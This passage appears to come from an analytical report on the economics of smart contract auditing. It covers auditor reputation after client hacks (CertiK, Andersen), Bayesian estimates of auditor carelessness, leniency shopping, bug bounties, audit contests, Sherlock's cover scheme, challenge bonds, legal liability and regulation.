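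CertiK faced a more serious controversy in February 2025 over its audit of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value, for Huione Guarantee. DL News' *CertiK apologises after doing work for Cambodian marketplace tied to forced labour* reported that the marketplace offered money laundering, stolen personal data, and electric batons and shackles for use in forced-labor camps. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the crypto wallet MetaMask, drew attention to the audit.

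CertiK apologized, promised stricter vetting and said it would donate its fee. It explained that the request came from another company, which had passed an identity check. After finding issues in the audit, CertiK asked that company for more information about the team, and the company refused. CertiK then gave the stablecoin its lowest score and displayed a warning. These steps count in its favor, but the files listed in the audit report contained the name Huione, so whoever reviewed the code could have noticed who the real client was.

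Neither episode involved a missed flaw in a client's code, so CertiK's survival shows only that an auditor can stay in business after a scandal about its conduct. A developer who needs a code review by next month may not care much how the firm treated Kraken, or may even see its discovery of Kraken's flaw as a sign of skill.

CertiK's finances since then are hard to judge because most of the figures come from the firm. In a blog post, CertiK (2026) claimed over 5,000 corporate clients, $600 billion in assets secured and a valuation of over $2 billion. An earlier interview in the startup publication AlleyWatch cited over 1,000 clients and $70 billion secured. The client figures appear to be running totals, which don't fall when a customer leaves. The valuation is about the same as in early 2022, so it doesn't show growth.

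A paid article on the CBS News website goes further and claims that CertiK has over 65 percent of the global blockchain audit market. This is very hard to reconcile with the main study, in which the six largest auditors together reviewed between 17 and 53 percent of smart contracts, depending on the period. CertiK's share of revenue could be higher than its share of audits, since many of its competitors charge far less, but CertiK is a private company and doesn't have to publish the accounts that would show this.

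Ronghui Gu, CertiK's co-founder and chief executive, also said in CoinDesk's *How CertiK rebuilt trust after Huione-related backlash* (2026) that the firm had raised more than $240 million and had more than that in the bank. If that is right, CertiK has earned at least as much as it has spent. But DL News puts the total raised at $296 million, in which case a balance slightly above $240 million would mean the firm had spent more than it earned.

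Some investors still have confidence in CertiK. In January 2026 Gu said that Binance had invested a further tens of millions of dollars and become the firm's largest shareholder. Binance was already an investor and works in the same industry, so its decision is weaker evidence of CertiK's reputation than an outsider's investment would be.

Gu also announced in January that he planned to list CertiK on the stock market, which he called "a natural next step." In February he told CoinDesk that there was no concrete plan or timetable and that the media had exaggerated his remarks. A listing would help show whether CertiK lost business, because the company would have to publish its revenue. CyberScope's prospectus, for example, showed a fall in annual clients that could not be seen in its running total.

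Audits were still CertiK's main source of revenue in February. Gu said the firm had tightened its identity checks since the Huione affair and now watched closely how clients used its reports. Clients still advertise its work. In an October 2026 press release, *CoinDepo Publishes Outcomes of CertiK Web Application Security Assessment* (Coinspeaker, 2026), the crypto company CoinDepo announced that CertiK had assessed its web application, and directed readers to the results on CertiK's Skynet site. The release shows that CoinDepo considered CertiK's name worth publicizing, but it is little evidence of what users thought of the firm.

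CertiK might have grown faster without these controversies, but neither the thefts from its clients nor its own mistakes drove away its largest investors or ended its audit business. Gu has good reason to present the controversies as lessons learned, since he is now trying to sell to banks, which tend to be more careful about whom they hire.

### Auditors that shrank or closed

Hacken is the clearest example of a large auditor that shrank after a client's hack, but it is still in business. Moody's Ratings, the exchange Bybit and other well-known companies contributed to its *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026). Hacken's business may also have shrunk less than its market share, since more protocols now buy audits.

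Other firms did well soon after a client's loss. S&P Global bought OpenZeppelin, one of Balancer's auditors, less than a year after the theft from Balancer. Arbitrum was still publishing new reviews by Trail of Bits, another of Balancer's auditors, in November 2026. Sophisticated customers may have concluded that these auditors weren't to blame. If so, the firms' continued business doesn't show that customers ignore bad work.

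The closure of a small audit firm would be harder to trace. A firm that sells reports for $300 has little invested in its name, so its founders could close it and start again under another one. Researchers who study only the six largest auditors would miss such closures.

In financial auditing, Arthur Andersen collapsed after a scandal at one of its clients. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. US prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002 for shredding documents related to Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. The firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all of its clients and staff.

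The law played a large part in Andersen's collapse, which is often explained as a loss of reputation. American public companies must have an auditor that regulators accept, and a convicted firm could lose the right to do that work. Staying with Andersen was therefore a legal risk for its clients, however good they thought its audits were. They also needed a new audit every year, so all of them soon had to decide whether to keep the firm.

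A smart contract auditor doesn't hold a license that could be revoked after a client is hacked. Many of its past clients paid for a one-time review, so they have no ongoing agreement to cancel. They may also have a reason to defend the auditor in public, because their own websites still display its badge.

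## How much can a hack tell the public about an auditor?

One hacked client is weak evidence that an auditor is careless, especially if the auditor has many clients. This matters because the usual argument for letting clients choose their own auditors depends on the public learning from failures.

### Why reputation might keep auditors honest

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) made the standard argument about financial audits, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) set out its steps. An auditor bids low to win a new client and earns the money back in later years, when its staff know the client's business and can work faster. A client that threatens to leave therefore has some power over the auditor. But an auditor that is publicly caught relaxing its standards for one client may lose its other clients too. Their future business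 acts as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and an auditor with more clients has more to lose.

Suppose an auditor can make $50,000 by doing one client a dishonest favor, and the public has a 10 percent chance of finding out. Each of the auditor's other clients is worth $20,000 in future profit. If all of them would leave on finding out, a firm with 100 other clients would lose $200,000 on average and should refuse. A firm with five would lose only $10,000 on average, so the favor would be profitable. But if only a fifth of the clients would leave, the large firm's average loss falls to $40,000, and the favor becomes profitable for it too.

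Simunic and Stein thought it extreme to assume that a disgraced auditor loses all its other clients. They also thought the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering errors was vague. The second objection is important for smart contracts because the main worry there is that auditors miss flaws. A large firm has more to lose from carelessness, but it also has more to gain, because it saves money on every review it skimps on.

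The argument also holds only if people notice failures, blame the right firm, and remember the failure when they next choose an auditor. Smart contract failures are easy to notice because anyone can see a theft on a public blockchain, whereas a company's false accounts may stay hidden for years. Working out whom to blame is much harder.

### What a hack is worth as evidence

An invented example shows how much a customer should learn from a hack. Suppose half of all audit firms are careful and half are careless. On average, thieves rob 2 of every 100 clients of a careful firm and 6 of every 100 clients of a careless one. The two rates average 4 percent, close to the hack rate in the main study.

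Bayes' rule tells us to start with the odds that the firm is careless, here 1 to 1, and multiply them by how much likelier its record would be if it were careless. For rare, independent events, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* hacks when the average is *m*:

*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

Dividing the result for *m* = 6 by the result for *m* = 2 gives the odds of carelessness for a firm with 100 clients:

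odds = 3ᵏ × *e*⁻⁴

Each hack triples the odds. The firm's record of 100 clients that thieves could have robbed counts in its favor, multiplying the odds by *e*⁻⁴, or about 1/55.

| Hacks among 100 clients | Probability that the firm is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 93% |

For a firm with only five clients, the probability that it is careless is 45 percent before any hack, because five clients are too few to show much. One hack raises this to 71 percent. The hack triples the odds of carelessness for both firms, but the larger one has 99 other clients without a hack, which is evidence that it is careful.

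Customers who reasoned this way would mostly stay with a large auditor after a single hack. Market share may therefore have recovered as quickly as Landsman and colleagues measured because customers judged, correctly, that one hack wasn't enough reason to leave. The recovery doesn't prove that they are forgetful or indifferent.

### Why lists of failures mislead

A guide from CoinGecko, a website that lists token prices, advises projects to check whether an auditor's past clients have been hacked. The advice is reasonable, but a raw count of hacks is unfair to large firms. In the example, a firm with 20 hacks among 1,000 clients is almost certainly careful, while one with 3 hacks among 50 clients has a 79 percent chance of being careless, yet a raw count would rank the first firm as far worse.

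Dividing an auditor's hacks by its number of clients fixes that problem but doesn't account for how risky the clients were. Simunic and Stein give an example from financial auditing. One auditor catches 90 percent of errors, and its clients each have a 20 percent chance of a serious error. After a clean audit, the chance that an error remains is about 2 percent. A better auditor catches 95 percent, but its clients each have a 50 percent chance of a serious error. The chance that an error remains is then about 5 percent, so the better auditor's clean reports would be wrong about twice as often.

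CoinGecko's guide recommends looking at the size of an auditor's past clients, because larger projects attract more hackers. An auditor whose large clients have not been hacked deserves more credit than one whose clients were too small to attract hackers.

Simunic and Stein suggest watching for an unusual rise in a firm's own failure rate, which could mean its work has become worse. They were thinking of successful lawsuits, in which a court has already considered whether the auditor did enough. For hacks, the comparison makes sense only if the firm's mix of clients has stayed about the same, and most firms have too few clients hacked in a year to distinguish a real change from chance.

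The public also lacks the figures to compare auditors fairly. Beyer kept the audit firms in his data anonymous, and outsiders can't count the audits that a firm's clients keep private.

### Hacks that no code review could prevent

Thieves also steal keys and exploit systems that no auditor agreed to examine. Suppose this adds 3 hacks per 100 clients for every audit firm, and the public can't tell them from the others. A careful firm now has an average of 5 hacked clients and a careless one has 9. The odds become

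odds = 1.8ᵏ × *e*⁻⁴

so each hack multiplies them by 1.8 instead of 3. Four hacks among 100 clients now give a 16 percent probability of carelessness, not 60 percent, and it takes seven to make carelessness more likely than not. To become 95 percent sure that a careless firm is careless, the public would typically need to see the results of about 230 clients, twice as many as before. A small auditor might take many years to review that many.

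Real hacks may be even weaker evidence of an auditor's carelessness than those in the invented example. In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found earlier public audits for 68 of them. In 46 of those cases, the attack exploited something outside the scope of every audit they could find. In 20, it exploited something at least one auditor had agreed to review, and they couldn't settle the other two. With the same ratio of out-of-scope to in-scope hacks, the invented example would have about nine out-of-scope hacks per 100 clients, and each hack would multiply the odds that the auditor was careless by only about 1.4.

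Two of the three researchers work for ack3, a security company whose reviews include an AI scan of material beyond the agreed code, so they have a commercial interest in showing that narrow scopes are a problem. They also relied on a single judgment of the scope in each case. Some out-of-scope thefts exploited contracts that a code review could have covered if the client had paid for it.

The largest thefts get the most publicity, but in this dataset they were the least informative about auditors. Attacks outside the audit's scope caused 94 percent of the losses at audited projects, or 72 percent without the two largest thefts, so a customer who judges auditors by the headlines will mostly be judging them on things they did not review.

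Reading the audit reports helps customers identify out-of-scope hacks. If they could set aside all of them, each remaining hack would again triple the odds. But few customers will do the necessary research before asking for a quote. Gattermayer and colleagues had to search the archives of projects and auditors and read every earlier report they found, and they still couldn't establish the audit history of 32 of the 135 incidents.

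Even a hack that clearly shows an auditor's failure may not reflect the quality of its current work. For the 20 hacks within an auditor's scope, the closest relevant review was 3 to 56 months old at the time of the hack, with a median of 18 months. By then, the people who missed the flaw may have left the firm, or the firm may have improved its methods. An auditor that has recently become careless could also keep a good record for a year or more.

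### Whom to blame

Reading the audit report doesn't always show who was at fault. Feng and colleagues compared the audit reports for 43 projects with the attacks that followed.

| What the report showed about the exploited flaw | Projects |
|---|---|
| The auditor had reported it | 7 |
| The auditor had looked for that kind of flaw and missed it | 11 |
| The report didn't mention it | 25 |

The auditor clearly failed in the 11 cases where it looked for the flaw and missed it. In the seven cases where it had reported the flaw, the client often deserves more of the blame, since three clients had done nothing about it and one had fixed it only partly. Either side could be responsible for the 25 flaws that the audits didn't mention, because the client may have excluded the relevant part or the auditor may never have thought of the attack. Auditors could therefore have missed between 11 and 36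 of the 43 flaws, or 26 to 84 percent.

Having several auditors makes blame harder to assign only if their scopes are unclear. Suppose a careful firm misses 10 percent of serious flaws and a careless one misses 30 percent. If two firms independently read the same code and a thief then exploits a flaw in it, both firms missed it. The odds that each firm is careless triple, just as they would if it had been the only auditor.

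The hack is much weaker evidence of carelessness if the public knows only that one of the firms read the faulty code. If two firms are equally likely to have read it, the hack multiplies each firm's odds of being careless by about 1.7. If there are four, as a visitor to Balancer's website might have assumed, it multiplies them by 1.3. An auditor therefore benefits when the public doesn't know who reviewed what. Sherlock gave up that benefit when it accepted responsibility for missing Euler's flaw.

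A missed flaw also counts for less against each auditor if three good firms read the same code and all missed it, because the flaw was probably unusually hard to see. The overflow at Cetus may have been such a flaw.

### Clients who prefer a lenient auditor

The example so far assumes that customers want a careful auditor. Users do, because they lose their deposits if a flaw survives. But clients choose the auditor, and some mainly want a cheap badge before launch. A record of missing flaws might not deter them, and a reputation for asking few questions could even attract them.

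Credit-rating agencies, which are also paid by the companies they rate, have faced the same conflict. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes two former executives of Moody's, one of the largest agencies. Thomas McGuire said that the agency's main motive was to preserve its track record. Mark Froeba described an aggressive effort to make the agency's culture "business-friendly", so that it would be less likely to give tougher ratings than its competitors.

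Both could be true under Bouvard and Levy's model. Good sellers want an accurate certifier because its approval is worth more. Bad sellers want one accurate enough for buyers to trust but lenient enough to approve bad sellers. A certifier that earns a fixed fee from each applicant makes the most money by attracting both kinds of seller.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the pattern. Equal numbers of careful and careless teams are considering an audit. Users value a badge at $100,000 multiplied by the share of badge holders that are careful. Careful teams always pass, but because they can win users in other ways, they seek an audit only if the badge is worth at least $60,000. Careless teams pay $20,000 to attempt an audit, and they get the badge only if the auditor misses their flaws.

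| Careless teams caught | Value of the badge if both kinds apply | Careless team's average gain before the fee | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $53,000 | $47,000 | Nobody |
| 50% | $67,000 | $33,000 | Both |
| 90% | $91,000 | $9,000 | Careful teams only |

If the auditor catches only 10 percent, careful teams leave, and the badge becomes worthless to careless teams too. An auditor that catches 90 percent could double its customers by becoming less thorough. In the full model, a certifier whose reputation is too strict lowers its accuracy to show future bad sellers that they have a chance of passing.

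Bouvard and Levy assume that a certifier can't raise its fee as its reputation improves, but smart contract auditors can. The large price differences between firms suggest that thoroughness is profitable for the expensive ones. Bouvard and Levy also assume that everyone learns the product's true quality after certification. Users of smart contracts learn it much more slowly, which makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient without losing their trust.

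Competition between certifiers can help or hurt in this model. If each seller can have only one certificate, good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers have to follow them. If sellers can collect several, certifiers share the same customers, and each has more reason to be lenient. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, the published version of the paper, says only that this "may" happen. DeFi projects can collect several audits, and *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (Bourveau, Brendel and Schoenfeld, 2023), an early version of the accounting researchers' archive study, found that 519 of about 4,300 ventures had bought at least two.

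*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) describes a "double reputation", in which a rating agency seems credible to investors while issuers privately know it is lenient. Frenkel expects this mostly in markets with few issuers, such as the one for mortgage securities. Smart contract auditors have thousands of clients, many of whom buy only once, so a private reputation should be harder to build. But a developer can read published reports and see which firms rarely find anything.

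### Is there evidence of shopping for leniency?

The best evidence comes from another market, vehicle emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers gain little from an honest failure, though, since the pollution mostly harms other people. A protocol's developers have more reason to want an honest audit, because a hack can destroy their business.

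Clients of financial auditors seem to behave differently. In a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies tended to prefer auditors that did better in inspections by the US audit regulator. Nobody publishes comparable inspections of smart contract auditors, so even a client that wanted the most careful firm would struggle to identify it.

The evidence on smart contracts is indirect. TechRate's success with cheap reports that listed no issues is what we would expect if projects wanted easy badges, but it could also reflect many small projects with simple code and little money. Landsman and colleagues found that protocols with a large public following or more outside funding were more likely to hire a top-tier auditor. After being hacked, clients of smaller firms also tended to switch to a top-tier auditor rather than seek a lenient one. But those clients were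 probably trying to win back trust, and the team behind a new token that needs a badge quickly may choose very differently.

Bourveau and colleagues found that over 70 percent of ventures with several audits changed auditors between the first and the second, which they attribute to the auditors' different expertise. Clients who picked each auditor at random, in proportion to market share, would have changed about nine times in ten, so the observed rate is not unusually high. It also doesn't rule out shopping for lenient auditors, because it doesn't show whether clients left after harsh reports or went to firms that find fewer problems.

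A direct test would compare clients who received many serious findings with similar clients who received few, and check which group more often moved to more lenient firms. Public archives are poorly suited to this because a client can withhold a harsh report and publish only the one it bought afterward. A researcher would need the audit firms' records, since the firms know which of their clients never released a report.

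## What besides reputation could make auditors careful?

Most audit contracts pay a fixed fee, so an auditor that finds ten serious flaws earns the same as one that finds none. If customers also can't tell careful firms from careless ones, the auditor has little financial reason to spend another week on the code. Projects, auditors and regulators have devised several ways to change this, not all of which reward the same thing.

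| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers payment | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fee audit | The project | Delivery of the report | Issuing a report |
| Bug bounty | The project | A valid report of a flaw, usually in live code | Finding flaws |
| Audit contest | The project | Valid flaws reported before a deadline | Finding flaws, especially ones that others miss |
| Cover scheme | The auditor or its investors | A theft through the reviewed code | Not missing flaws |
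| Bond | The auditor | Proof that the auditor missed a flaw | Not missing flaws |
| Lawsuit | The auditor or its insurer | A judgment or settlement | Avoiding provable negligence |
| Legal requirement | The regulated company | A deadline or a launch | Issuing a report |
| Certification | The project | An assessment against a standard | Issuing a certificate |

When projects pay only for flaws, a researcher who reads a contract thoroughly and finds nothing earns nothing, so nobody has a reason to record which parts are sound. Projects therefore tend to use both audit firms and pay-per-flaw programs, at different times. In Landsman and colleagues' data, audit firms did over 91 percent of the reviews before launch, while bounties and contests made up 77 percent of those after it.

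### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for the flaws they find. The project publishes a list of rewards, often through a platform such as Immunefi, and researchers report flaws privately so the team can fix them first. Rewards range from a few hundred dollars for a minor flaw to over a million for the worst. The offer stays open while the code changes, and the project owes no rewards if nobody finds anything.

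Bounties turn up flaws that auditors have missed. Sherlock, the audit company that later accepted responsibility for Euler's flaw, once paid a $250,000 bounty for a flaw in its own system that could eventually have let a thief drain a large part of the pool that held its investors' money. Trail of Bits had recently audited the contract, and Sherlock and Certora had both audited the Euler function it relied on. The attack would have required a six-month wait and billions of dollars in flash loans, which helps explain why three good firms overlooked it.

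A bounty is much less likely to win over a thief. The Block reported that Sherlock had been offering $500,000 for critical flaws in Euler when the attacker took $197 million. On money alone, the bounty was the better choice only for someone who expected less than a 0.3 percent chance of keeping the stolen funds. The attacker later returned most of them, so the theft was probably a worse deal than it looked. But a project with $200 million in deposits can't offer as much as a confident thief expects to keep, so its bounty works mainly by giving honest people a reason to look for flaws.

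Both sides of a bug bounty can cheat. A project that has just learned about a critical flaw can call it minor or out of scope and pay less. Researchers can submit dozens of speculative reports, or withhold a real flaw until deposits have grown enough that the team offers more. An auditor's employee could leave a flaw out of the audit report and later claim the bounty under another name.

In an advertisement, *Are you ready to massively improve your smart contract protocol’s security*, Sherlock offered to pay its clients' bounties for critical flaws in code it had audited, in return for a monthly fee. Sherlock would then have to pay whenever an outsider found a critical flaw that its reviewers had missed.

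### Do bounties reduce hacks?

Landsman and colleagues collected almost 100,000 monthly observations of protocols. They found that a protocol with a bounty was about 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked in the following six months than a similar protocol without one, a statistically significant difference. For comparison, being a lending platform raised the risk by 1.8 points.

Two patterns would make bounties look more protective in this result than they are. First, most hacks happen early in a protocol's life and most bounties start after launch, so the months with a bounty come disproportionately from protocols that have already survived the most dangerous period. The researchers don't appear to have adjusted for a protocol's age. Second, many teams open a bounty because thieves have just robbed them, and an empty protocol is unlikely to attract another theft.

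The study also reports smaller losses after a protocol adopts a bounty. This adds little, because the average again includes months without a hack as zero losses, so fewer hacks would lower it even if each theft were as large as before.

The researchers tried to account for selection by repeating their ChatGPT test. After the chatbot's release, teams with public code became 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a bounty, relative to other teams. From this, the researchers estimate that a bounty reduces the risk of a hack by about 28 percentage points. But a typical protocol's risk was only about 4 percent to begin with, so it can't have fallen by that much.

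The bounty test also fits badly with the study's test of top-tier auditors. The bounty test implies that these teams had fewer hacks than others after ChatGPT's release, while the auditor test implies that the same teams had more. The samples differ, so both could be true, but if ChatGPT changed both habits at once, neither test can isolate the effect of one.

Bounties probably help, since each payout for a serious flaw removes something a thief could have used. How much they help is still unknown.

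### Audit contests

In an audit contest, many reviewers examine the same code for a few days or weeks and split a prize according to what they find. Code4rena, which made the format popular, has run more than 450 of these contests, with independent judges deciding which submissions are valid, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper extracts 7,711 findings from 388 Code4rena reports, or about 20 each. These include tips for saving transaction fees, so the average isn't comparable with the similar figure for Arbitrum's audits.

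Sherlock published detailed rules for its own contests. The project first fixes the exact version of the code and pays in advance. The length of the contest depends on the amount of code, from about three days for 500 lines to about 25 days for 4,000, the average length in Arbitrum's program. Judges then throw out invalid reports, group together those that describe the same flaw, and grade each flaw. Only high and medium flaws earn money, and a high one is worth five times as much. If *n* people report the same flaw, each of them gets

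*w* × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

points, where *w* is 5 for a high flaw and 1 for a medium one. Each reviewer's share of the prize equals their share of all the points.

One of Sherlock's examples has a $100,000 prize and four valid flaws. Sherlock sets aside $3,000 for whoever reported each flaw first, and the formula would divide the other $97,000 like this:

| Flaw | People who found it | Points each | Payment each |
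|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5.00 | $47,200 |
| High | 4 | 0.91 | $8,600 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.45 | $4,200 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.18 | $1,700 |

The person who alone found one high-severity flaw earns more than five times as much as each of the four people who found the other. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to look where others find the work tedious or difficult. But they have no reason to help each other, and some flaws are easier to find when two people combine what they know.

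Sherlock designed the formula to stop people from reporting one flaw under two names. This works if nobody else has found the flaw, because a second name lowers the cheat's total from 5 points to 4.5. But if one other person has found it, a second name raises the cheat's total from 2.25 points to 2.7. Sherlock's other rules make this harder, because an account can't collect money until it has submitted two valid flaws, and at least a fifth of its submissions must be valid. Sherlock introduced those conditions because it was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest.

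Somebody also has to check the repairs after a contest, but checking them earns no points. Sherlock paid one highly ranked reviewer a fixed $7,500 to $12,500 a week to lead each contest and check its repairs. The leader lost a quarter of that pay for finishing outside the top ten. Sherlock also held back the last quarter for up to two weeks after the repairs were checked, and could give it to anybody who found a critical flaw the repairs had introduced. The penalty is only a few thousand dollars, but it falls on the person who made the mistake, which is rare in this business.

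Sponsors can adjust a contest's rules to suit their needs. In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) invited researchers to examine a major upgrade to Ethereum over four weeks. Flaws reported in the first week earned double points, and those reported in the second earned 1.5 times the usual points. This gave researchers a reason to report flaws immediately, when the developers had the most time to fix them.

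Landsman and colleagues count contests together with bounties, so their results can't show whether contests work on their own. By October 2026 Sherlock had marked its contest rules as deprecated and replaced contests with a service called Audit Engine, which combines general AI models, specialized AI auditors and human researchers who bring their own AI tools. Sherlock says the aim is to find as many real flaws as possible per dollar. AI has made plausible but wrong reports very easy to write, which may be one reason open contests became less attractive.

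### Sherlock's cover for its own mistakes

Sherlock also tried the most direct remedy, compensating clients when a thief exploited code it had reviewed. Investors, whom Sherlock calls stakers, deposited money in a pool and earned interest on it. Protocols paid an annual premium for cover. After a theft, the protocol filed a claim, and the pool paid if either of two committees decided the agreement covered the theft. In 2022 Sherlock offered up to $10 million of cover on every audit and told protocols that this aligned its incentives with theirs.

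Euler, the big test, had up to $7 million of cover. Sherlock paid only $4.5 million because the policy also limited the payout in relation to the size of the pool. That was about 2 percent of what the thief took. Limiting payouts this way protects the pool but leaves clients with the least cover just after another client's claim has drained it. Sherlock had also bought cover for itself, and Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records a $1 million payment toward Sherlock's costs. Sherlock said no auditor had previously paid back millions of dollars for a missed vulnerability.

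The payment nearly ended the scheme. DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%* reported in 2023 that the pool had shrunk to about $3 million, while Sherlock was still providing $16.5 million of cover to almost a dozen protocols. Besides the Euler payment, Sherlock had lost $4 million when a borrower defaulted, because it had lent out some of the stakers' money to earn more interest. Thieves had also robbed a second client, Sentiment, whose code had been the subject of Sherlock's first contest, although 90 percent of that money came back within two days.

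The premiums had been far too low. Protocols paid 3 percent of their cover each year, which breaks even if a client makes a full claim about once in 33 years. Many hacks wouldn't have qualified for a payment, but new protocols had about a 4 percent chance of being hacked in six months, which clearly made them a bad risk at that price. At that rate, the $16.5 million of cover would have brought in less than $500,000 a year, so the Euler claim equaled about nine years of premiums.

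Most of the people who lost money had not reviewed the code. Stakers could lose up to half of their deposits on a single claim, and one told DL News that he had lost around 70 percent in total. Sherlock's managers also had a lot at stake. Co-founder Jack Sanford called payouts like Euler's an existential risk to the company. But stakers could discipline the reviewers only by withdrawing their deposits, and to decide when to withdraw, they had to judge an auditor's quality from a handful of hacks, just as customers do.

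Sherlock has since cut its promises.

| When | Maximum cover | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 million | Offered on every audit |
| A later version | $500,000 | Included with every audit, for bounties and thefts |
| 2026 | $500,000 | Optional, for approved code only, at an extra charge |

Under Sherlock's current terms, the amount of cover depends on what the audit found. Each medium-severity flaw adds one point and each high-severity flaw adds five, and Sherlock multiplies the total by a factor for the type of audit. Code with no points can get the full $500,000. An ordinary staffed audit that finds one high and two medium flaws scores 10.5 points, which allows $100,000. At 30 points, the cover falls to $1,000.

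This scale gives Sherlock an incentive to audit carefully, because every flaw it reports reduces what it might owe later, and a lazy audit that finds nothing exposes it to the largest possible claim. The scale is also a reasonable measure of risk, since code with many known flaws probably has more that nobody has found. However, it gives clients who want more cover a reason to argue that the flaws in their code are minor.

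However, the terms considerably reduce Sherlock's financial risk. Payment isn't guaranteed even for a valid claim, and the cover applies only to approved contracts for a limited period. Sherlock describes audited code as "insured" on one of its sales pages, but states in its disclaimers that the scheme is not insurance. The maximum payout is now a twentieth of what Sherlock offered in 2022, and would have covered about 0.25% of Euler's loss.

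### A bond that challengers can win

A cover scheme pays only after a theft. Under a system proposed in *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), an auditor would lose money as soon as somebody proved that it had missed a flaw. The system is designed for checking work in general, and smart contract audits are one of the paper's examples. The audit team deposits a bond and submits its report. For a set period, anyone can test the same code, and a challenger who demonstrates a flaw wins the bond. A judge, who has also deposited money, settles disputes, and the losing side can appeal to another judge. If no challenge succeeds, the report becomes final and the auditor gets its bond back.

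Challengers will take part only if they expect to make money. Let *F* be the cost of searching the code and *P* the chance that the search finds an error. The bond *B* is large enough to attract challengers if

*B* > *F* / *P*.

Suppose a search costs $20,000. If a challenger has a 10 percent chance of success, the bond must exceed $200,000 to make the search worthwhile. That is about four times the price of an average Arbitrum audit. If the auditor is more careful and the chance is only 1 percent, the bond must exceed $2 million. Better auditors therefore need larger bonds to attract challengers.

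Shi and Joo expect AI to solve this by making searches almost free and detection almost certain. Cheaper searches would help. At $1,000 each, the careful auditor's bond falls to $100,000. But they define *P* as the probability that an error exists, not the probability of detecting one. If auditors use the same AI tools before they submit their reports, fewer errors will be left to find, and *P* will fall. Shi and Joo also suggest subsidizing some challengers. This would work even if the bond were too small, but somebody has to pay for the subsidy, and it looks a lot like an ordinary bounty.

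The strongest argument for bonds is that they would cost careless auditors more. Shi and Joo treat a correct report as free of risk, but even a good auditor can't be sure that its report is correct. Suppose challengers find every remaining flaw and the bond is $200,000. An auditor that leaves a flaw in one report out of ten loses $20,000 per audit on average, and one that does so in half of its reports loses $100,000. Both would have to raise their fees to cover these losses, the careless one by much more. Customers could then learn something about an auditor's confidence in its work from the price it charges.

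Auditors and thieves could still game the design. An auditor that discovers its own mistake after submitting the report could get its bond back by asking a friend to challenge the report, unless the system destroyed part of the bond. A thief who found a flaw could keep quiet until the challenge period ended and users had deposited money. No auditor would risk a bond as large as the $223 million that Cetus lost. The proposal includes no data from real audits, and both of its authors work for Operator Labs, which shares its name with the system.

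### Can a victim sue the auditor?

Through 2025, no court appears to have held a smart contract auditor liable for missing a flaw. Some disputes may have ended in settlements or arbitration that outsiders wouldn't hear about.

The client is in the best position to sue because it has a contract with the auditor. But contracts for this sort of work commonly limit damages, often to the fee. If Euler had paid the average price of an Arbitrum audit under a contract with that limit, it could have recovered about $50,000 of the $197 million it lost. The client would also have to prove that the auditor had worked carelessly, which is hard without an accepted standard for audits.

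Depositors usually have no contract with the auditor. The best-known American precedent on whether such outsiders can sue is *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case about financial audits. New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a careless audit could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence, although it could sue for fraud. The judges worried about making accountants liable to an unlimited number of strangers. Many American courts have since allowed claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on its work. Depositors could argue that they belong to such a group, since a smart contract auditor knows that users will see its report. But a public protocol's users are the kind of open-ended group that worried the court.

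Auditors write their disclaimers with such claims in mind. In its published disclaimers, Sherlock says it does not guarantee that code is free of flaws or that a review will find any particular flaw. It adds that its agreements are generally with protocol teams, not users, and that users should not assume anybody will reimburse them. It also tells teams to avoid public statements that imply a guarantee. Sherlock operates through a foundation in Panama, so a depositor elsewhere would first have to work out which country's courts could hear the case. A disclaimer doesn't always hold up in court, particularly against a claim of fraud, but it makes a lawsuit more expensive and less certain.

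More liability wouldn't necessarily produce better audits. A firm that fears lawsuits can work harder, but it can protect itself more cheaply by narrowing the audit's scope and lengthening its disclaimers.

### What regulators require

Governments have begun to require security reviews from some crypto companies, but they mostly let the companies choose the reviewer and the method.

| Rules | Is a review required? | Do they set its content? | Do they license smart contract auditors? |
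|---|---|---|---|
| EU, MiCA | No, but issuers must disclose the result of any audit | No | No |
| EU, DORA | Yes, regular testing of important systems | In part | No |
| Dubai | Yes, yearly and before new systems | In part | No |
| Hong Kong, trading platforms | Yes, before listing most tokens with smart contracts | Only its aim | No |
| United States | No general federal requirement through 2025 | No | No |

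The European Union's main law on crypto-assets, Regulation 2023/1114 or MiCA, has applied in full since December 30, 2024. Anyone who offers a token to the public generally has to publish a white paper, and an annex to the law requires it to include the outcome of any audit of the technology. If regulators enforce this requirement, it could stop a client from hiding a harsh report and publishing a kinder one. The law also makes issuers, but not auditors, liable for misleading white papers. Its recitals exclude fully decentralized services that have no intermediary, so the law doesn't cover some DeFi protocols.

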